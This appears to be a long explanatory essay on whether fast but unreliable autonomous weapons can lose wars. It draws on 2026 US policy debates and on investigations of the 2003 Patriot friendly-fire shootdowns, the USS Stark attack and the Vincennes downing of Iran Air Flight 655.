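# Why fast but unreliable autonomous weapons can lose anyway

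## The claim that the faster side wins, and the reply to it

An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Armies and navies have had roughly this kind of weapon for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles, and the war in Ukraine has pushed both sides towards drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots. Militaries that want more autonomy often argue that machines decide faster than people and that the side that decides faster wins, so a force that keeps a person in charge of every shot will lose to one that does not.

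Critics accept that machines are faster but deny that speed alone decides who wins. A fast weapon that often fires at the wrong target may kill its own side's pilots or use up its ammunition on decoys, until its commanders switch it off. The disagreement is about how much reliability a force can give up for tempo, which is how fast it goes from detecting something to acting on it, compared with its opponent. Reliability is how often a weapon does what its user intends, including in unusual conditions and against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

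### The case for speed

The idea that the faster side wins owes much of its standing to John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot turned theorist, who described combat as a cycle of four steps: observe, orient (work out what the observation means), decide and act. Each pilot's move changes what the other has to observe. If one pilot completes the cycle sooner, the other keeps responding to a situation that has already changed, and he may lose even though his aircraft is just as good. Boyd's admirers have applied the cycle to whole armies, sometimes leaving out his insistence that orientation matters most. If a pilot misunderstands what he sees, going through the cycle faster only makes him act on the mistake sooner.

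The argument is stronger for missile defence. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers about 1.7 kilometres a second, so a radar that detects it 100 kilometres away gives the defender just under a minute. If the radar needs 10 seconds to establish a track and the interceptor needs 20 to reach the missile, less than 30 seconds remain for a decision. If ten such missiles arrive together, an operator who handles them one by one has under three seconds for each. In Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton accepts this part of the argument, agreeing that human involvement in missile defence adds a delay that makes a successful interception less likely.

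Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has made a similar argument for speed. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that he described on a podcast in early 2026 a scenario in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He saw little risk in letting a machine respond, because in space "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon’s 55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes an exchange with a senator in which he specified that these are the first 90 seconds after launch, when an interceptor in orbit might catch the missile "before it separates into decoys and multiple munitions". This is the strongest form of the speed argument, because a defender who acts early enough never has to tell the warheads from the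 decoys. The interceptor would belong to Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield. According to Sherman (2025), *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, holds that the shield's whole command system must run without human input.

Some also fear that a rival will automate first. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. But they also write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, though Russia has come closest with a model called the V2U. One of their main reasons for wanting autonomy also has little to do with speed. A drone that depends on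 a radio link is useless once the enemy jams the link.

Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela, both of the US military academy at West Point, made the general case against self-restraint in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*, before the Pentagon revised its rules in 2023. They argued that states that hold back give up technology that "could be decisive in a future conflict" where speed and accuracy are critical. They wanted both speed and accuracy, and added that international law already prohibits autonomous weapons whose performance is unreliable. Fear of a rival is a reason to race only for someone who already accepts that speed wins. If fast but unreliable weapons lose, a rival that rushes to field them harms itself, and nobody needs to race it.

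### The speed of a weapon and the speed of a decision

These arguments tend to run two speeds together. A weapon's speed is how fast it travels. The speed of a decision is the time between detecting a target and committing to fire. The attacker's weapon sets the defender's deadline, and deadlines differ enormously. A jet flying at 250 metres a second takes almost seven minutes to cover the 100 kilometres that the missile covered in one, and an intercontinental ballistic missile needs about half an hour to arrive. A defender who decides in one second rather than sixty gains nothing when the target leaves him six minutes, and he forgoes the time in which a second radar or a radio call might have told him what the target was. (If the jet carries missiles of its own, the deadline is the moment it launches them.)

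Duels are different because they have no fixed deadline. When two tanks sight each other at the same moment, each side is trying to fire first, so each second may count.

### What an official and a company said in 2026

The broadest official endorsement of speed is the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the US Department of Defense. Pete Hegseth signed it on 9 January 2026. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means that an AI system pursues what its users intend.

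The sentence is about how fast the department adopts AI, not how fast weapons should fire. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He also created a board with power to waive non-statutory requirements, and named test and evaluation among the areas from which officials should clear "blockers". This part of the memorandum bears on reliability, because testing is how a military learns in peacetime the ways a weapon fails. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* complains that the strategy counts adoption as success and leaves out reliability and performance. This is a little unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", though he asked for no measure of reliability as such.

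The reply came seven weeks later from a supplier, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". But he called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital, said fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable. He worried about American troops as well as civilians, so his objection was as much military as moral. He gave no error rates, and his claim covers only general-purpose models as of February 2026, not the purpose-built software in an existing missile defence.

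The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which cut off its defence work. According to the SecurityWeek report, Michael said this was because Anthropic kept offering exceptions for particular cases, such as the hypersonic missile, and because he could not foresee every use of AI over the next 20 years.

Before Amodei made his argument about harm, the defence analyst Branko Ruzic had made one about time in *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). Ruzic imagines a programme manager who objects that thorough testing will make the force too slow, and replies that skipping the tests is slower. He says testing takes weeks, while a system that kills allied soldiers halts operations for months and damages confidence for years. This reply addresses speed directly, but Ruzic supports it mainly with an invented near-miss and a short account of one real accident, in which an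 American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003. His time estimates would still need to be checked.

American policy calls for both speed and reliability. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its rules on autonomy in weapons. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises faster adoption and systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a hurried update could endanger American troops and allies if it cut testing short. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

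### Who or what decides to fire

In semi-automatic mode a weapon finds and tracks its target but fires only if a human approves. In automatic mode it fires unless a human stops it. If the operator hesitates, the semi-automatic weapon holds its fire and the automatic one shoots.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) draws much the same distinction in its own terms. A weapon that can select and engage targets unaided counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it, in which case it is "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The label can depend more on policy than on engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes weapons that can run fully autonomously but that militaries field as semi-autonomous by doctrine alone.

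The 2023 rules already allow for much of the speed argument. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt if they target objects and not people. Michael's other favourite example, a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers, seems to qualify as long as someone can intervene. The argument is harder to settle for weapons outside the exemption.

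Whatever the mode, a person or a machine must first identify whose aircraft is on the screen. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio system that sends an aircraft a coded question and treats a correct coded answer as proof that the aircraft is friendly. A missing answer is much weaker evidence that the aircraft is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder doesn't answer either. Michael takes identification for granted when talking about hitting "something that's trying to get you". Brookings recounts that the crew that killed the two men in the Tornado also believed they were firing at a missile on its way to destroy them.

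### Four kinds of unreliability

A single accuracy figure for a weapon combines two kinds of error, and the difference between them matters a great deal in war. A missed engagement is a failure to fire at a real threat, or a shot that comes too late. A false engagement is a shot at the wrong thing, such as a friendly aircraft, an airliner or a decoy. With the same sensors and software, making the weapon readier to fire reduces missed engagements but increases false ones, and making it less ready to fire does the reverse. The Department of Defense directive states that minimising failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Slowness also causes missed engagements, so the argument for speed is partly an argument about reliability.

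Brittleness and enemy-induced failure can each cause a miss or a false engagement. A brittle system works well in the conditions its designers expected and fails badly outside them. In Small Wars Journal, Ruzic gives the example of a Soviet-era T-72 tank with an allied crew. An AI model that has learned to associate T-72s with the enemy may label this one hostile with 89 per cent confidence, based on its training data rather than on who is driving the tank.

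An enemy-induced failure is one that an opponent deliberately causes, for example by putting out decoys or by spoofing a sensor, which means feeding it false signals that it accepts as real. The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. This seems right, because a missile that hits a decoy has achieved nothing for the side that fired it, even if it worked perfectly as a machine. Ordinary testing copes badly with such failures. If a weapon fails in one situation in a thousand, and situations arise by chance, it will fail in about one engagement in a thousand. But an enemy who has discovered that situation will try to create it in every engagement.

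### Four ways to lose

The most direct way for a fast weapon to lose is to destroy its own side's forces. At the start of March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15 fighters. Nobody died, but New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) put the loss at nearly $250 million within minutes. Accounts at the time differed on whether a Patriot battery or a Kuwaiti jet had fired. The case is good evidence of how much friendly fire can cost, but it doesn't yet show that automation was the cause.

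A weapon can also waste its munitions. Bondar and Mande, in the CSIS paper, count about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025. A defence that fired one interceptor at each would have used 96% of them on drones. The drones were dangerous and the defence had to stop them, but guns and cheaper interceptors can often do that. A defence that cannot tell a drone or an empty decoy from a ballistic missile will run out of its best interceptors, and firing faster will only make this happen sooner.

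The political damage is harder to measure. In Ruzic's hypothetical case, an AI system nearly causes a strike on an allied convoy. He argues that if the strike had gone ahead, partners would have demanded a halt to joint operations and reviewed their intelligence sharing. Civilian deaths can have the same effect on an ally or on voters at home.

Finally, commanders may withdraw the weapon from some or all uses. Seventeen years after the Tornado's loss, according to Brookings, the US Army's manual let Patriot crews engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, where a human decides whether and when to fire. The stated purpose was "to reduce the risk of fratricide", or friendly fire. The Army had thus given up the Patriot's speed against aircraft, though crews still typically used automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which leave the least time to decide.

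Such failures don't have to decide a war. The coalition took Baghdad in 2003 despite the Patriot's errors. For the reply to hold, losing has to mean ending up worse off than with a slower but more reliable weapon. That comparison must give the battles that slow defenders lost as much weight as the accidents.

Four kinds of evidence bear on the claim that the faster side wins. Accident investigators can reconstruct an engagement almost second by second, but they investigate only when something has gone wrong, so their reports give no error rate. Combat records do include counts, but rules, weapons and enemies often changed together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Mathematical models show exactly how much accuracy a given gain in speed is worth, though only for the numbers the modeller chose. In experiments, researchers can vary speed and error separately, but usually against a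 simulated enemy and with nobody's life at stake.

Much of this evidence is older than modern AI. In many of the cases, a person fired the weapon, relying on a radar or computer display, and the automated weapons mostly followed rules that engineers had written by hand. Their error rates are a poor guide to those of a neural network trained in 2026. The situation their crews faced is more informative, because they had seconds or minutes to judge an object on a screen, often when most of the air traffic was harmless.

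## What investigators found about the 2003 Patriot shootdowns

Patriot crews worked in these conditions during the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where a few operators watch a screen, and it normally takes its orders from a battalion headquarters. The Army fielded Patriot in the 1980s to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to hit ballistic missiles, which were its only assigned targets in 2003. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. In the first two weeks of the war, Patriots shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen.

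### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry into the loss of its Tornado. On the night of 22 March, the aircraft had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado appeared on their screen as an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. The track now met every criterion for a hostile missile, so the crew followed their rules of engagement and fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

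Patriot's computer classifies missiles by how they fly and by other signs, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Aircraft usually launch such missiles, and according to CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*, no Iraqi aircraft were flying against the coalition. The broad criteria therefore guarded against a weapon Iraq could hardly have used, and they made it easier to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

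The Tornado did not respond because its transponder had failed without the crew knowing. Ground staff had checked the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any query during the flight. A power failure that triggered no cockpit warning seemed the most likely cause. The RAF had procedures for returning with a failed transponder, but a crew could follow them only if they knew it had failed. The Patriot battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the battery lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely, though it's unclear from the summary how Mode 1 would have helped if the power failure had disabled that too.

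The battery was also half cut off. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. This may be why they lacked the Mode 1 codes. It also kept the wider air picture from them, which the board thought would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. (The board listed "autonomous" operation among the contributory factors, but by this it meant a battery working apart from its battalion, not a machine choosing its own targets.)

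The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The board found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. So they had some time to spare, but their doctrine was not to use it. This is easier to see in hindsight than it was in the control station. If the symbol had been right, the crew could have lost their radar and perhaps their lives by waiting.

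The crew themselves decided to launch the missile, based on the computer's classification, and having a human in control did not prevent the shootdown. They had almost no other information to check the classification against, and the Army had taught them not to doubt the computer.

Investigators disagreed about how much the crew's preparation was to blame. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" without negligence, and blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board treated the transponder as one of several contributory factors and described the crew as fully trained, but for generic threats rather than those they would meet in Iraq. BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reports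 that a British coroner considered the crew inadequately trained, criticised the placing of the battery so close to a busy flight path, and called the deaths "entirely avoidable".

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) writes that some batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The system could then track and classify a target, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's study of its crews after the war.

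Patriot radars continued to alarm allied pilots after the Tornado's loss. A few days later, an American F-16 pilot who believed an enemy radar had targeted him fired a missile at it, damaging a Patriot battery's radar but killing no one. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the crew had left the battery running automatically while they took cover.

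On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying his F/A-18 back from central Iraq to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings that Central Command released 20 months later. A Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also detected the jet and took it for a missile aimed at the battery and the troops it was defending. Each report seemed to corroborate the other, and the operators at both batteries and the command centre grew "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. According to the Post, the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. White saw them and turned, but they followed him.

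Hawley gives a different account, in which the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track caused by radar interference. The battalion's tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know they were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The interceptor was a newer type with its own seeker for the final approach. There was no ballistic missile at the predicted location, and the seeker detected the F/A-18 instead.

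So the accounts differ both on what the crews saw and on what the battalion ordered. Central Command described a real jet that three teams misread. Hawley described a missile that was never there and an order that its giver did not intend as an order to fire. On the order, Central Command's own wording fits Hawley better than the Post's paraphrase does. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary: the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", two interceptors launched, and soldiers violated the proper procedures for obtaining that status. On the false track Hawley's version is less secure. Ten years earlier, Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, had himself written of a jet that the system misclassified as a ballistic missile. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

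Both versions could be partly right. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested how a real aircraft could produce a false missile track. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If two Patriot radars in the same operating mode track one aircraft, the second radar's pulse may bounce off the aircraft and reach the first radar slightly late. The first radar then processes it as an echo of its own pulse from something further away. Light travels 30 kilometres in a tenth of a millisecond, and the radar halves that distance to account for a round trip, so a delay of that length places the "ghost" 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. For certain altitudes and distances between the radars, the ghost's apparent height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of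 a ballistic missile.

Postol's title presents this idea as a guess. But the Arms Control Association says an Army report also named interference between electronic signals as a possible contributor to the mistaken shot. If something like this happened, the second battery's report did not confirm the first. Suppose each of two radars shows a false missile once in 1,000 looks. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong together once in a million, so a crew can reasonably trust two matching reports. But if the same fault produces both errors, the second report adds almost nothing. This worry applies even to Central Command's version, because both batteries were looking at the same jet with the same kind of radar and software.

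Hawley also recounts that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and based on hindsight. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

A weapon that sometimes kills its own side's pilots may still be worth having, so its successes matter too. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the whole campaign and judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were assigned to defend. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and considered the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Boese reports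 in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that Patriots did not engage six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land.

Such figures call for some caution. After the 1991 Gulf War, the military and Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, claimed success rates of up to 80 per cent. Congress's auditors later found that Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Iraqi missiles, according to NBC News. The 2003 count is more reliable because of the other sensors. The 2003 targets were also easier in that they were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as the 1991 Scuds had.

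The coalition flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while the enemy fired nine missiles. The board put this at about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With 60 Patriot fire units on the ground, it reckoned that Patriots had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very small probability of error could end in a shootdown. It criticised the system's operation as "largely automatic", with operators whom the Army had trained to trust the software. The board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require such a design, but nine missiles in a month were far from a heavy attack, and it recommended giving operators more control.

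The board found two further weaknesses that would have mattered however fast the system operated. Mode 4 identification friend or foe (IFF) performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. Patriot batteries also exchanged data poorly with the other air defence systems, so a battery could be "very much alone".

How bad the error rate looks depends on what one divides by. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American units, of which two hit friendly aircraft, or 18 per cent. Divided by sorties, two shootdowns come to roughly one in 20,000. Both figures are correct. The second is the more useful to a pilot who wants to know whether he will get home. A commander who is deciding whether to let a battery fire has more use for the first, and by that standard almost one shot in five went at a friend. (An engagement can involve more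 than one missile, so "shot" is a little loose.)

### How Patriot lost its authority to fire

Patriot units work under the operational control of the Air Force. After the second shootdown, Hawley writes, the Air Force took Patriot "out of the fight" by denying the units all authority to engage on their own, even in self-defence. Crews could then fire only when the Air Force controller specifically authorised it, and ballistic missiles often leave too little time for that. A timeline in Postol's slides gives three to four minutes between launch and impact for Iraq's shorter-range missiles, including about 40 seconds before the missile rises above the horizon.

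This is strong evidence for one part of the case against fast, unreliable weapons. Patriot had a perfect or near-perfect record against its intended targets, yet commanders gave up most of its usefulness to stop it hitting their own pilots. The resulting defence was also slower than a more cautious one would have been from the start, because a crew in semi-automatic mode does not have to ask another service for permission.

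The evidence about the withdrawal's drawbacks is weaker. No more ballistic missiles came, which Hawley attributes to luck, and Baghdad fell a week later. If Iraq had fired several missiles together in those last days, the restriction might have led to more deaths than the two shootdowns did, though crews might have fired anyway. The restriction outlasted the war in some form. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot shot.

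### Software, training or procurement

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Safeguard's makers could accept a high risk of error because it would have fired only in a nuclear war. Patriot operates in the lower air, where airliners, friendly jets and missiles mix, and the same kind of logic was brittle there. The automatic mode was also mostly all or nothing, so operators had few points at which they could intervene. Early guidance to crews was not to use it. Then in 1991 Scuds arrived too fast for the semi-automatic mode, the automatic mode seemed to work, and the Army came to rely on it.

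The Army had warnings before the shootdowns. Hawley reports that operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying targets, but that software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and that crews did not learn about it in training. According to CBS News, Patriots with simulated missiles "shot down" all four F-16s in a formation during one exercise.

A second explanation is that the crews were poorly trained. The Army's own inquiry criticised their training for teaching "rote drills" at the expense of judgement, and said Patriot was too lethal for people with so little preparation. According to an Army briefing that Government Executive obtained, operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and so had become worse at tracking aircraft. Hawley agrees that training was poor but doubts that better training would be enough, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that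 is nearly always right. The general who commissioned his study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) thinks that explanations of this kind start too late. In his view, the critical choices come years before the military runs a system, when officials write the requirements and a contractor writes the software. He objects that two established theories of accidents both concentrate on how the military runs a system once it has it. "Normal accidents" theory holds that some disasters are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one fault sets off the next before anybody can step in. "High reliability" theory holds that organisations with experienced staff and a habit of learning from mistakes can run such systems safely, as the US Navy does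 with its nuclear submarines.

The US military usually buys software in a fixed sequence of requirements, design, development, testing and fielding, which engineers call a waterfall. Operators give feedback near the end, when changing the design costs too much. Ding argues that this is why Patriot's identification problems lasted so long even though pilots and crews knew about them. His most vivid example is from 1991, when a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the system running so long. Spending time with the crews might have corrected that assumption.

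Ding's account explains well why nobody repaired known faults, but it is less convincing about why these two jets went down. The same way of buying software also produced the Patriot that hit nine missiles, and if nearly every American weapon was developed by the waterfall method, that method cannot explain why some of them shoot at friendly forces and others don't. His contrasting case, a successful program for planning the 2021 Kabul airlift, was not a weapon. He also argues that more experienced operators could not have cut the risk much because they had too little time and information. That is hard to reconcile with the RAF board's finding that a short delay would probably have been enough to save the Tornado, since a crew trained to allow for doubt could have waited.

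The F/A-18 shootdown supports the argument better, if Hawley's account is right. He says the designers had built an automatic mode with no intermediate setting, so commanders improvised one. As a result, an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire. Recognizing this danger took some expertise, but a better design would not have had it.

### What the Army fixed

In December 2004 the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* listed changes including satellite radio links between battalions and the higher headquarters that authorise engagements, and software that classifies objects better. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes the most telling change, a new setting called Weapon Safe that replaced the standby trick. It requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track, and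 Hawley calls it a step back from fully automated operation. Trainers now include incidents like those of 2003 and teach crews how to question the system's classification. The RAF's commander called for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

The Army found it harder to change training and staffing than equipment. Training did not become much longer, and the Army kept moving operators to new posts before they had mastered the job. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. The later rule that crews may engage aircraft only in manual mode makes sense given these problems, because it does not depend on having an expert at the screen.

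### What the inquiries could not show

The boards of inquiry reconstructed the two shootdowns in great detail, but Patriots also raised false alarms that ended without a shot. CBS News cites an Army report that Patriots at "various" places across the theatre displayed ballistic missiles that did not exist. The computers usually corrected themselves. A reporter embedded with one battery once saw a Raytheon technician run into the command post, shouting at the crew not to shoot. Nobody died in these incidents, and the published findings omit why the crews held their fire and how often such false alarms happened. Without knowing how often, we cannot tell whether the crew that shot down the Tornado was unusually trusting of the system or just unlucky.

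It matters just as much that the investigators did not establish how much Patriot's speed helped. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles but did not report how many a slower Patriot would have missed. Crews working under Weapon Safe might have hit all nine, since the missiles came over 30 days and not in one salvo. The RAF board could conclude that waiting would have saved the Tornado because it already knew the object was a Tornado. If the object had been an anti-radiation missile, the same delay might have been fatal, but an inquiry into a false engagement has no such case to examine.

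Investigators had reasons not to give a full account of even the engagements they studied. Ding observes that serving officers usually sit on investigative boards and prefer not to implicate the senior officials who bought the system. The Defense Science Board's full report and the Army's own inquiry into the shootdowns are classified, which is partly why the public record still contains two versions of how Nathan White died.

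## Airliners shot down by air defences on alert

Unlike the Patriot inquiries, the US Navy's record in the Persian Gulf allows a comparison between a crew that waited too long to fire and one that fired too soon. The Navy was protecting shipping there during the war between Iran and Iraq. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark held their fire while an Iraqi jet attacked them, and 37 of them died. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which they had mistaken for an Iranian fighter, killing all 290 people on board.

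### USS Stark

An American radar plane had been reporting the Iraqi jet for about an hour before the jet attacked the Stark. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *stark report*, the ship's own radar found the jet at 8.58 p.m., 70 nautical miles (about 130 kilometres) away. At 9.02 the jet's radar briefly locked on to the ship. A minute later a sailor asked the duty officer for permission to send the pilot a warning, and the officer said, "No, wait." The jet turned towards the Stark at 9.05, but the officer didn't notice until 9.07, as the pilot launched the first of two Exocet missiles. That missile struck at 9.09. The inquiry that the U.S. Navy (2018) released found that the crew used no weapons or countermeasures.

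The officer's assumption that the jet was harmless had some basis. Iraqi pilots had flown about 330 such missions in nine months and had hit 40 ships, but never an American warship. The rules of engagement already allowed the Stark's captain to defend his ship before it took a hit. However, the crew had left their Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down missiles, on standby. A sailor had also switched off the audible alarm for incoming missiles because, he said, it went off too easily. False alarms therefore helped cause the failure to engage the missiles. The attack is also evidence for the speed argument, because the Phalanx might have stopped the missiles in automatic mode, although they came in near the edge of its arc of fire.

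Three days earlier, the crew of the destroyer USS Coontz had handled a similar approach by an Iraqi jet. When it came within 39 miles, they asked the pilot to identify himself. While they waited for an answer, they turned the ship so that its weapons could aim at the jet, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff, which confuses a missile's radar. The jet never turned towards the ship, and the crew did not fire. Preparing quickly had given them time to wait before deciding whether to fire.

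After the attack on the Stark, the Navy revised its rules of engagement and reminded commanders that they could respond before being shot at. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the Stark's captain and weapons officer received reprimands and would leave the Navy.

### Seven minutes on USS Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced air defence system, which combines a powerful radar with computers to track many objects at once. On the morning of 3 July 1988, its crew were fighting Iranian gunboats. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an official Navy history, recounts that Captain Will Rogers had crossed into Iranian waters, against standing orders, after a gunboat fired near his helicopter. When one of the ship's guns jammed, Rogers turned so sharply to aim the other that loose equipment flew around the command centre.

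Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iran's air force also used. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, puts just over seven minutes between the first radar contact, at 47 nautical miles, and the decision to fire. Rogers had known of a possible threat for about half of that time, and most of his attention was on the gunboats. He had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles, but he held off because his crew had detected none of the radar signals a fighter would usually give off. He made the decision when the aircraft was about 10 miles away.

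The crew's first mistake came early, when a sailor queried the aircraft by IFF, saw a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and announced an F-14. Flight 655 sent only a civilian code throughout. The sailor's equipment received replies from one area, which he had to move by hand to follow the aircraft, and he left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought the equipment could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

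Several things might have corrected the mistake. One sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, which Cox attributes partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the late take-off. An officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The crew also radioed repeated warnings and got no answer, but most were on a military frequency. Fogarty thought the airline pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control to monitor the civilian distress channel. Recent experience also suggested a military aircraft. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners.

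In the last minute a petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending. The recorded Aegis data show that it climbed throughout, from about 11,000 feet at 15 miles to nearly 13,000 at launch, and his own screen would have shown the same. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had the altitude on his screen but passed on the report without checking it.

Nobody has settled why the petty officer got this wrong. Fogarty suggested that he may have called out the falling range and that others mistook it for altitude. Navy medical experts thought that stress had led him to fit what he saw to the attack he expected.

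Cox has a different explanation. Aegis gives each aircraft a track number, and the Vincennes first tracked Flight 655 as 4474. The computer then switched to 4131, the number the nearby frigate USS Sides was using, and 4474 passed to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474, thinking it was still Flight 655, and his crew told him it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

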